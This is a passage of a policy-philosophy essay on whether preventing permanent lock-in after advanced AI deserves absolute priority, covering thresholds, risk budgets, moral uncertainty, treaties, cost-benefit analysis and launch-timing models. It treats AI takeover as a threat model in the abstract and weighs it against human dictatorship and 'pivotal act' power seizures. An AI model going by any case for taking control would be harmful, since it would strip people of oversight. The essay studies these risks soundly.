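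A view can violate continuity and still be coherent. As Smith explains, a ranked series of scales can represent preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other standard axioms. He also points out that many people would refuse any gamble that risks a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds.

But the same people take such gambles constantly. In Smith's example, someone drives to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, knowing that a fatal accident is possible. Most people would see nothing wrong with this, but it would be forbidden if avoiding deaths had lexical priority over relieving headaches.

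### The problem of risk

Philosophers call this the problem of risk. Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises it with the case of a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. An absolute ban on killing the innocent gives no obvious answer, because it doesn't specify how probable the skier's innocence must be before the ban applies.

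Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory in which one kind of reason always outranks another. He argues that defenders must say the higher reason takes priority either at any probability above zero, only at certainty, or above some threshold in between.

If any added probability of an irreversible outcome is enough to rule out an option, lower goals never affect the choice. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between two AI systems for diagnosing cancer. The first would save 10,000 more lives a year, but its maker is slightly more powerful, and buying it would add one in a billion to the chance that the company eventually locks in its control. Lexical priority would require the ministry to buy the second. No one can estimate probabilities that precisely, so in practice 10,000 lives a year would depend on forecasting errors.

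Strict priority would also use up budgets. Huemer makes this point about the view that great art outranks any amount of lesser good. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with training and pay, so on that view all charitable money should go to art, and perhaps all public money beyond what police, roads and similar functions need. Research into preventing lock-in could likewise take unlimited funding, since another year of it would always have some chance of helping.

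A ban on *creating* any risk of lock-in would be even less usable than a rule to minimise the risk. Huemer notes that a strict Kantian who must never break a promise could do nothing, because any act might break a promise they had forgotten. A government under such a ban couldn't deploy AI, prohibit it or leave it to others, because each could help somebody entrench their power.

Applying the priority only to lock-ins that are certain to happen creates the opposite problem. The rule would never apply, because nobody is ever certain that a policy will cause lock-in. It would not even forbid a general from giving one person control of an entirely automated army, because that person might turn out to be generous.

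### Ignoring small risks

The remaining option is to set a threshold. Suppose governments agree to ignore any risk of lock-in below 0.1% and to let nothing outweigh a risk above it. The health ministry can then buy the better diagnostic system, but the general can't hand over the army.

The difficulty is that ignored risks add up. If governments and companies take 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.09% chance of causing lock-in, the chance that at least one of them does so is

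1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%.

Every one of these actions complied with the rule, but just two of them together carry a risk of about 0.18%, which is over the threshold. Huemer argues that if each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both, but under the threshold rule doing both can be wrong.

Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if she cuts both. His principle covers only acts that are fine "whether or not" the other is done. Cutting either wire is fine only if she leaves the other alone, so the case is no exception. Some AI policies may work like this. Automating the police might be fairly safe while human soldiers could still refuse an unlawful order, and automating the army might be fairly safe while human police could arrest its commanders, but doing both might be very dangerous. A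 careful planner could notice that interaction, but the thousand small risks total 59% without interacting.

The threshold fails for prevention as well as for harm. Suppose each of two research projects has a 0.09% chance of preventing a lock-in. If a funder considers them separately, each project's chance is below the threshold, so the money should go to a hospital. But if the funder considers them as a single grant, their combined chance is above the threshold, so the funder must support both, no matter how many patients the hospital could treat.

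One response is to apply the limit to a whole series of actions. But Huemer shows that this can prohibit even very cautious policies. Suppose each action carries a 0.0001% risk, a thousandth of what the limit permits. A million such actions would together still have a 63% chance of causing lock-in.

It is also unclear whose actions belong in the series. If each company counts only its own, 100 companies could each take a 0.09% risk and together create a risk of 8.6%. If each company counts everyone's, it may be unable to release a harmless product because its competitors used up the risk allowance last month. Huemer raises the same problem for juries. A jury would need more certainty to convict a defendant today if other juries had been convicting people all year.

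### Who could object?

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that a threshold can avoid these paradoxes if the prohibition protects individuals, and so depends on what each person is entitled to object to. Criminal trials show how this might work. A court system that tries a million people will almost certainly punish some who are innocent. But each defendant can object only to their own risk of being wrongly punished, and if that risk is small, nobody has a strong enough objection to rule out trials.

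This reply may help with trials, but it does little for lock-in, because a lock-in would affect everybody at once. The thousand small actions all endanger the same people, rather than a different person each time, so each person ends up with a 59% chance of living under a lock-in. Any of these people could reasonably object to the series as a whole.

Huemer also finds cases where limits on individual risk lead to terrible choices. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier has two ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the missile, since nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk.

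### Which risks count as small?

A threshold also requires people to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. Suppose a plan carries a 0.5% chance that one of ten equally matched companies will lock in its power. As a single risk, this is five times the limit of 0.1%. But a planner could count it as ten separate risks of 0.05%, one for each company, and ignore them all because each is below the limit.

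Listing every possibility in full detail doesn't help. Smith shows that good outcomes then become improbable too, until everything falls below the threshold and nothing is left to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) defends absolute moral rules against the problem of risk, and Smith credits him with the idea of combining ranked scales with a threshold for ignoring small risks. To avoid ignoring every outcome, Lee-Stronach suggested ignoring one only if it is improbable compared with the most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but the verdict can still change with how people divide up the others.

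Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how *abnormal* the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. For example, someone who spends an hour without protection in a ward full of contagious patients has only a tiny chance of catching the disease in any particular second. But catching it in that second would need no special explanation, so they can't ignore the danger by dividing the hour into seconds.

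This fits some of the AI cases well. If a president with an army of robots that obeyed nobody else seized permanent power, the event would need no elaborate explanation, whereas a lock-in that began with a hospital's choice of diagnostic software would need one. Listing the ten companies separately would make no difference, since a takeover by any one of them would be no stranger than a takeover by another.

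But abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. In Smith's system, the possibility that at least one of several things will happen is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If each of the thousand small risks is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is a lock-in caused by any of them, and a planner could ignore a 59% chance of disaster. People would also disagree about what is normal for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Almost any lock-in would seem abnormal to those who expect AGI to leave politics much as it is, but not to those who fear a takeover.

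### Letting ordinary benefits level off

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolute priorities can work within orthodox expected utility theory. As Smith describes the approach, each extra minor harm counts for less than the one before. One headache might count as −1, two as −1½ and three as −1¾, so that no number of headaches reaches −2. If a death counts as −2, it is worse than any number of headaches without being infinitely bad.

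Suppose the ordinary benefits of AI can never add up to more than 100 points, and a lock-in would be a loss of 1,000. No benefit could then justify a lock-in that was sure to happen. A 1% risk of lock-in would count as a loss of 10 points, so a benefit of 11 points could justify it, but no benefit could justify a risk above 10%. The health ministry could buy the better system, and because every risk counts in proportion to its probability, nobody could make a danger disappear by dividing it into smaller risks.

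Of all the repairs, this one deals best with risk, because it keeps the strict ranking only for outcomes that are certain. Lock-in is never certain, so people always weigh it against everything else.

The levelling-off is also hard to defend. Smith objects that it places different values on different people's wellbeing, since a headache matters less if many others already have one. Similarly, a medicine that cured a billion people would count for less if AI had already cured a billion others. Lock-in is bad largely because it could deprive people of health, freedom and happiness for a very long time. If the total value of such things can't exceed 100 points, it is hard to see how losing them could subtract 1,000. A lock-in that filled the world with suffering might be that bad, but most of the lock-ins that worry people would not be.

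### When two irreversible harms conflict

There are several irreversible harms, and reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of another. This report has so far simplified the problem by treating lock-in as a single danger that a policy makes more or less likely.

Consider AI takeover and human dictatorship. A government might put all advanced AI development into one secure national project. Without competitors it could test its systems slowly, which should make an AI takeover less likely, but whoever ran it would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. The figures here are invented and, for simplicity, treat the two outcomes as mutually exclusive:

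| | AI takeover | Human dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing projects | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| One national project | 3% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The national project has the lowest total probability of AI takeover or dictatorship, but that total treats the two outcomes as equally bad. The project lowers takeover risk by 2 percentage points and raises dictatorship risk by 1.5 points, so it is better only if a dictatorship would be less than a third worse than an AI takeover (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

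People could reasonably disagree about that, because the value of a dictatorship depends heavily on the dictator. To choose between the projects, the government has to put some weight on how much worse one outcome would be than the other.

A strict priority rule could try to avoid weights by ranking the harms themselves, with AI takeover first. But then a policy that cut the risk of takeover from 5% to 4.99% would be right even if it raised the risk of dictatorship from 2% to 60%. Banning any increase in either risk doesn't work either. The government couldn't move from competing projects to a national one, or back, because either move would raise one of the risks, so the ban would preserve whichever arrangement already existed.

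Forethought's world government case involves the same kind of conflict. Extinction there is so much worse than the mild authoritarian lock-in that counting the two equally would be even harder to defend.

Lexical priority can formally include weights like these. In Smith's system, one death can score −1 on the first scale and two deaths −2. A planner could put the expected loss from every kind of lock-in on the first scale, weighting worse lock-ins more heavily, and all other benefits on the second. This gives sensible answers when irreversible harms conflict. But almost every important decision about AI affects the first scale, so the planner would maximise expected value while ignoring every ordinary benefit.

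It is also unclear why those benefits should be left out, since a planner who compares dictatorship with AI takeover has already accepted that terrible, permanent outcomes can be weighed against each other. The first scale would also need a cut-off for permanence. Suppose it covers only regimes with at least a 90% chance of lasting a million years. A regime with an 89% chance would then go on the second scale, and the slightest increase in the probability of a regime at the cut-off would outweigh any increase in the probability of this one, although the two are almost equally permanent.

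### What remains of the priority

A less absolute priority could take several forms. Here is how four of them would apply to policies A, B and C, with the numbers again chosen for illustration:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tie-breaker: among policies within 2 points of the highest expected value, choose the one with the lowest risk | B |
| Threshold: exclude any policy with a risk above 5%, then maximise expected value | C |
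| Budget: keep the total risk from this decision and another 5% risk below 12%, then maximise expected value | B |
| Weight: deduct 100 points times the probability of lock-in | B |

A tie-breaker reverses the lexical order, putting expected value first and lock-in second. It needs a margin, because exact ties are as rare in expected value as in risk. Two points would be reasonable if nobody can estimate expected value more accurately than that. The rule sacrifices little expected value and is easy to accept, but it can never justify a precaution that sacrifices more than the margin. If B were worth three points less than A, the government would have to choose A even if A doubled the risk of lock-in.

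A threshold is more demanding, but it also satisfies Rawls's condition, since people can meet a definite limit and then attend to other things. The exact limit matters a great deal, though. At 5% the government must choose C, at 7% it can choose B, at 10% it can choose A, and at 3% it has no permissible option. Thresholds work best for a few large, separate decisions, such as whether to let AI command an army, where small risks have little chance to accumulate.

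A risk budget addresses accumulation by limiting total risk. To keep the total from 1,000 independent actions below 10%, each could carry a risk of about 0.01% on average, roughly a ninth of the risk that could be ignored under the earlier threshold. But someone has to manage and divide the budget, and no institution has that authority over every AI company and government. The limit may also be impossible to meet from the start. If rivals already create a 15% risk and a planner can reduce it only to 13%, a 12% budget rules out every option, including that reduction.

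Dividing a risk budget well requires something close to a weight on risk. In the example, moving from C to B gains 12.9 points of expected value for two more percentage points of risk, or 6.45 points per percentage point. Moving from B to A gains only 0.375 points per percentage point. If the planner's other projects could gain about one point per percentage point, the planner should choose B and leave the rest of the risk allowance to them. Trading value for risk at that rate is the same as setting a penalty of 100 points for a lock-in.

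Huemer recommends giving violations an explicit, finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an action with weight *W*, one with probability *p* should count with weight *pW*. Suppose a lock-in would mean a loss of 1,000 points in total. Each of the thousand actions with a 0.09% risk then adds an expected loss of at most 0.9 points, and people should take it only if its benefit exceeds 0.9 points. If people take all thousand actions on that condition, the combined benefit is more than 900 points and the combined expected loss is about 594. Under this rule, unlike under the threshold, actions that are worth taking separately are also worth taking together.

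Huemer stresses that a finite weight can still be very large. People who accept a finite weight can hold that only extreme circumstances would justify violating someone's rights, and they can say the same about risking a permanent dictatorship. They give up only the claim that no benefit, however great, could justify even a tiny increase in risk.

Using weights does require choosing a number for the penalty. In the three-policy example this is fairly easy, because every penalty between 37.5 and 645 leads to B. But weights leave room for self-deception, since an official who wants policy A can get it by estimating its risk at 7% instead of 10%. A fixed limit is harder to argue around when a policy's risk is well above it. That is a practical reason to adopt one, even for someone who thinks lock-in is only finitely bad.

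## Do moral uncertainty and the need for agreement justify a near-absolute rule?

A finite weight on preventing lock-in could still be so large that people would almost never override it. Even someone who accepts that lock-in is only finitely bad has several reasons to want such a near-absolute rule. People may be wrong about what is valuable, rivals may need a rule they can all accept, powerful people may abuse any exception, and probability estimates may be too unreliable to use in weighing outcomes.

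### If nobody knows which values are right

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), AI alignment researcher Nate Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. Almost everyone today would call that a disaster, and people 2,000 years from now might say the same about locking in ours. Soares concludes that nobody should lock in the moral opinions of humanity today, or those of any company, government or nation. People with opposing values can all accept this argument, because any of them might be mistaken and lock-in would take away their chance to find out.

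One objection is that some people are confident in their values. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its values are right, and thinks a society that stayed open would have a 60% chance of settling on the right ones. By its own estimates, it should lock its values in. A government that was only 50% sure would reach the same conclusion if it expected its successors to do worse. So doubting your own values justifies leaving the question open only if you also expect other people to improve on them.

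Suppose five governments are each 90% sure of values that conflict with the others'. At most one of them can be right. If each is equally likely to end up in charge, letting the winner lock in its values gives the right result at most 20% of the time. Keeping the future open is better even if open societies reach the right result only 30% of the time. This is a good argument for adopting a rule before anyone knows who will win. It is less likely to persuade a government that has already won and still believes its own values are the right ones.

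People who care most about preventing suffering raise a harder problem. One commenter on Soares's essay argues that the risk of lock-in should lead people to fight against bad futures rather than for particular good ones. But the commenter admits that people who are free to choose their future might choose torture, and dreads being offered a button that would end suffering forever but also lock in the commenter's own opinions about what makes life good.

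If the two parts of that offer can be separated, moral uncertainty is a strong reason to refuse the second but only a weak reason to refuse the first, because nearly every moral view condemns torture. A permanent ban could still be badly worded, for example by leaving out digital minds that can suffer, so it would be sensible to make the ban much easier to extend than to repeal. If the two parts can't be separated, someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters far more than anything else should press the button. Moral uncertainty therefore supports a strong presumption against locking in *contested* values, which is narrower than a rule against all lock-in.

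### What rivals could agree on

The United States and China are unlikely to agree on what an ideal society looks like, but they might agree that neither wants to live under the other's permanent rule. Rivals have found such common ground before. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley mention the joint declaration by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five countries didn't have to settle their other disputes before signing it, though it committed them to very little.

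It is harder for states to agree on preventing lock-in than on preventing nuclear war because each state may regard its own dominance as safe. American officials might see a world led by the United States as a guarantee of freedom, while Chinese officials see it as the outcome to prevent.

Two rival states could both want a treaty even if they disagree about which lock-in would be bad, as long as both are sufficiently afraid of losing. Suppose each state values its own dominance at 80 points, its rival's at −100, and a world that neither dominates at 40. If each has an even chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10 points to each. Both would prefer a treaty that prevents either from dominating, which is worth 40 points to each, even though each thinks its own victory would be the best outcome.

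In this example, a state should refuse the treaty once it thinks its chance of winning is above about 78%. Two rivals could both be that confident, although at least one would be wrong. The best time to negotiate is therefore before either side thinks it has won.

A treaty that banned "bad lock-ins" would fail, because each state would claim that its own dominance didn't count. A ban on specific acts that applied equally to everyone, such as claiming other star systems, could avoid that dispute. It would also have to be close to absolute. If a state could break the treaty whenever it calculated that the benefits were large enough, its rivals couldn't tell an honest calculation from cheating.

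It isn't clear that states could agree in time. In the discussion below Soares's essay, one participant suggests that only a year or so might pass between AI first matching top human scientists and humans falling permanently behind, and that even five years would be too short to build new international institutions by slow consensus. Another participant replies that arms control has often moved faster. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in August 1968 and states signed it in 1972, and the New START nuclear treaty took about two years.

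Even if states signed a treaty, someone would have to check that they complied. Half a century after states signed the biological weapons treaty, the body that implements it still lacks the power to investigate suspected breaches, and Shulman and Thornley recommend working to give it that power. A treaty on lock-in without inspections would be much more dangerous, because a state that cheated successfully might never face consequences.

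### Rules for people who mean well

A company's leaders could expect staff to resist an open plan to rule the world for the company's own benefit. They might meet much less resistance if they sincerely believed they were saving everyone, and they would find it easier to excuse each step to themselves.

Suppose the leaders of an AI project must decide whether to seize control to prevent a disaster. Seizing control would gain 100 points in one such situation out of 100 and lose 100 points in each of the other 99. The leaders judge correctly 90% of the time, whichever situation they are in. If they follow their judgement, they gain an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 points from justified seizures and lose 0.99 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.9 points from mistaken ones, so an absolute ban would be better by 9 points. When these leaders conclude that they must take power, they are right only about 8% of the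 time, even if self-interest doesn't distort their judgement.

The danger grows with the number of groups that could act. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take over, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers most likely to release dangerous AI are those who most underestimate the danger.

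Economists have another reason for preferring rules to discretion. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that chooses the best policy afresh each time can get worse results than one that binds itself in advance, because people anticipate its choices. If everyone knows the government will build flood defences once there are houses to protect, people will build on the flood plain. Similarly, if an AI company reserves the right to take power in an emergency, its rivals might hurry to act first.

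Soares accepts that this kind of power is dangerous, but he doesn't argue for a bright line against using it. He thinks some small group will probably have to perform a "pivotal act", a drastic intervention that stops anyone from destroying the world with AGI. His reasons are that governments aren't managing the problem and that the most likely result of doing nothing is extinction. If he is right, the figure of one situation in 100 is far too low. With the same stakes and the same 90% accuracy, discretion does better than the ban if seizing control is justified in more than a tenth of cases. That threshold would be lower if the disaster were much worse than a mistaken seizure.

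To guard against abuse, he argues that the group should end the emergency and then hand the long-term questions to a process that allows for moral growth, without making any lasting decisions itself. He is fairly optimistic that the group would do this, because he thinks anyone able to solve alignment and end the emergency must be unusually competent and sane, and because all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values.

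This optimism seems misplaced. The people who control the first AGI may be executives, generals or politicians. Even researchers who sincerely plan to give up power have never had to give up power over the whole world. One reader of the essay objects that planning for a pivotal act is itself risky when nobody yet knows whether international cooperation could work.

But Soares's proposal does suggest a better place for a bright line: whoever takes emergency action must not make permanent decisions about values, territory or succession. This rule is much narrower than a ban on all emergency action, which might be disastrous if the emergency is real. Breaking it would also be harder to excuse. The group's own promise to follow the rule is not enough unless other people can enforce it, and they might not be able to after a successful pivotal act.

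### When the probabilities are unreliable

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for lock-in. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not need them, but it is usually too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. If the higher figure has a 99% chance under either option, the first is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

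The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions:

- people can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results
- those results are realistic possibilities and not mere fantasies

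His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate policy fits too, and that people who argue about climate precautions are really arguing about whether the conditions hold. The same approach is useful for AI.

The condition on probabilities is at least partly met. Daniel Farber uses runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify, because nothing like it has happened before. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless cite Ord's figure of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. They note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Estimates for a permanent human dictatorship are probably no more reliable. Still, a rough estimate contains some information,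 so someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 20% shouldn't act as if it might be 99%.

Developing AI doesn't meet the condition about gains, because AI might cure diseases, end poverty and make a much better long-term future possible, and few people would be indifferent to that. The condition is more plausible for dominance. A country that shared the solar system's resources equally with nine others would still have about 200 million times the energy that reaches the whole Earth today. It might reasonably care much less about getting the other nine tenths than about avoiding permanent subjection. Maximin is therefore easier to justify as a rule for how states divide power than as a rule for whether they develop AI.

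The worst outcomes include permanent tyranny, which is clearly unacceptable. Whether they are realistic depends on whether the doubts about first movers and permanence are correct, but they don't need to be likely to pass this test. Scientists still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this disagreement could in theory justify precautionary regulation, whereas opponents of regulation use it as a reason to do nothing.

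The more serious difficulty is that maximin needs an option with an acceptable guaranteed minimum. Insurance works as an example because the policyholder loses only a known premium. A government that holds back from building AGI has no such guarantee, because a rival might build it and take over. If permanent dictatorship is the worst outcome of both building and waiting, maximin ranks them equally and can't guide the choice. It could help only if some option, such as an enforceable treaty under which nobody can dominate, secured an acceptable result.

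People who agree on being cautious may still disagree about which rule to follow. In a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Losing the lake would count as −12. A chemical might save it but would harm land animals, which counts as −5. The chemical could turn out to be essential, unnecessary or useless. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added and proves useless. But minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible gap between the result you get and the best one you could have had, recommends adding it. Doing nothing could leave you 7 points worse off than adding the chemical, while adding it could leave you at most 5 points worse off than doing nothing.

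*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), by the philosopher Lara Buchak, defends less extreme versions of precaution, which give extra weight to the worst cases but still consider the others. She bases them on risk-avoidance, a willingness to give up some average value for a better worst case.

One simple model of this attitude squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. In the earlier example, deploying an AI system now gives a 90% chance of a future worth 100, while waiting gives a 95% chance of a future worth 90. A lock-in is worth nothing in either case. Deploying has the higher expected value, at 90 compared with 85.5. Squaring the probabilities puts waiting slightly ahead, at 0.95² × 90 ≈ 81.2 compared with 0.9² × 100 = 81. If waiting reduced the value of the good future to 50, deploying would be far ahead under both methods.

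Risk-avoidance is therefore the first reason so far for weighted priority to add weight beyond what expected value already includes. Many decision theorists regard risk-avoidance as irrational, and it is debatable whether a government should apply its own caution to everyone else's future. But even someone who accepts risk-avoidance would let large enough benefits outweigh the risk.

### What irreversibility adds

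In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks why permanence should matter. In one sense every loss is permanent, because nobody can get back even an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle. To justify one, the harm must also be serious, much as a court will not issue a preliminary injunction just because a harm is irreparable.

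Sunstein identifies two things people might mean when they worry about irreversible harm. One is the loss of option value, which can justify paying a premium to stay flexible. The other is that what they lose is *incommensurable*, or different in kind from whatever might replace it. If tigers die out, paying people what they would have spent to save them doesn't make up for the loss the way paying for a stolen car does. Self-government may be similar, since people who lived in great comfort under a permanent ruler would have lost something that more comfort couldn't replace.

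This helps explain why lock-in can seem wrong even when everyone ends up rich. It doesn't make preventing lock-in an absolute priority, because Sunstein explicitly says that incommensurable goods aren't infinitely valuable. People still have to choose when two of them conflict, and he asks only that they not hide the loss in a single total.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein gives further grounds for special care over catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, and politicians delay acting when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. Giving catastrophes extra weight might correct both errors, but so would better estimates and stronger institutions. His other ground is the difference between known and unknown probabilities, and it depends on the argument for maximin.

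### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of strong precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and later work, he attacks the idea that governments must regulate any activity that might threaten health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. Regulation also creates risks, so such a principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating. For instance, restricting fossil fuels may lead countries to build more nuclear power stations, which have their own irreversible dangers.

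The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply that few people defend a principle this broad. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. A sensible principle would also prohibit any precaution that increased the overall threat.

This reply works for some decisions about AI. A one-in-a-billion risk from diagnostic software would be too speculative to trigger the principle. Unless a rival is about to do the same, giving one person command of a fully automated army clearly creates a larger risk of dictatorship than keeping human soldiers, and we don't need an exact probability to see that. Precaution can justify a firm prohibition when one option is so clearly riskier than the other.

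Precaution is much less helpful when there are severe dangers on both sides. A single national AI project, for example, makes an AI takeover less likely but a coup easier. Avoiding any increase in the overall threat then requires weighing one harm against the other, so precaution alone can't settle which option to choose.

### Could ordinary cost-benefit analysis do most of the work?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without giving it any special priority. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count only events that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such an event at about 1.85% over the next decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

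They then propose ten years of spending on measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring waterways for new pathogens, and research into AI safety. They expect the package to cost under $400 billion, including perhaps up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives on average. American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years.

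The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is that it would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which rests on their judgement. On the pessimistic assumptions, the package is worth $400 billion only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Farber's concern about unquantifiable probabilities matters most for this estimate.

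Shulman and Thornley compare cost-benefit analysis with a "strong longtermist" policy, under which a government would treat the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject this policy, so no democracy could sustain it. Under cost-benefit analysis, which American regulators already use, people would pay little more than their own safety is worth to them.

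They also claim that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures for protecting future generations, such as AI safety research, also save lives soon enough to pass an ordinary test. Further measures achieve less because they overlap with these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

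This is a strong argument about extinction, but it doesn't carry over easily to lock-in because the calculation counts only deaths averted as benefits. Preventing a permanent dictatorship that would take power without bloodshed would count for nothing. Research on controlling AI might prevent both mass deaths and an AI takeover, while measures against a human coup might save very few lives. So the claim that ordinary analysis achieves almost as much may not hold for lock-in.

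Shulman and Thornley would widen the calculation to include whatever citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments, including those to future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which help humanity recover but save few people now. Governments could extend this to lock-in by asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship. People might pay well over $5, since those alive today would have to live under one too.

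They also want longtermists to commit to this policy in politics and not to press governments, even in private, for more than it justifies. Otherwise the public may fear that longtermists would use any power they gained to impose heavy sacrifices, and may deny them any influence. This firm rule rests on the same concerns about agreement and trust as the case for a bright line against lock-in. But it limits how much governments may sacrifice for the long-term future, whereas strict priority would require them to sacrifice whatever prevention takes.

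## What does delay cost, and can prevention itself entrench something?

Most ways of preventing lock-in involve delay. In the treaty example, the governments lost 10 points by waiting ten years, but that figure was arbitrary. The real loss depends on whose interests count. People alive today could lose a great deal from delay, while civilisation as a whole would lose almost nothing unless the delay became permanent.

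### What people alive today lose

About 62 million people die each year, mostly from ageing and disease. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

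In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Suppose launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

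That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research is making progress, a much smaller risk can be a good reason to wait. Bostrom's next model has the risk start at *p* and fall at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400 a year). The best time to launch is then

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

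or immediately if this is negative. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of research would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
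| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The results can change a lot if people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit in the simple calculation falls from 97% to about 44%. In the timing model, discounting means that someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should once again launch immediately.

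Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is about 16 months. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

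The model probably exaggerates the urgency. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the actual number. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of 11 years instead of eight months for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

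The model also counts only human extinction as a failure, so a permanent dictatorship that cured ageing would count as a success. Even if life under the dictator were only a tenth as good as life today, 1,400 years of it would be worth 140 years at today's quality, and the simple calculation would favour launching at any extinction risk below 71%. The model is useful for estimating what people lose by waiting, but not what they gain if waiting prevents a lock-in.

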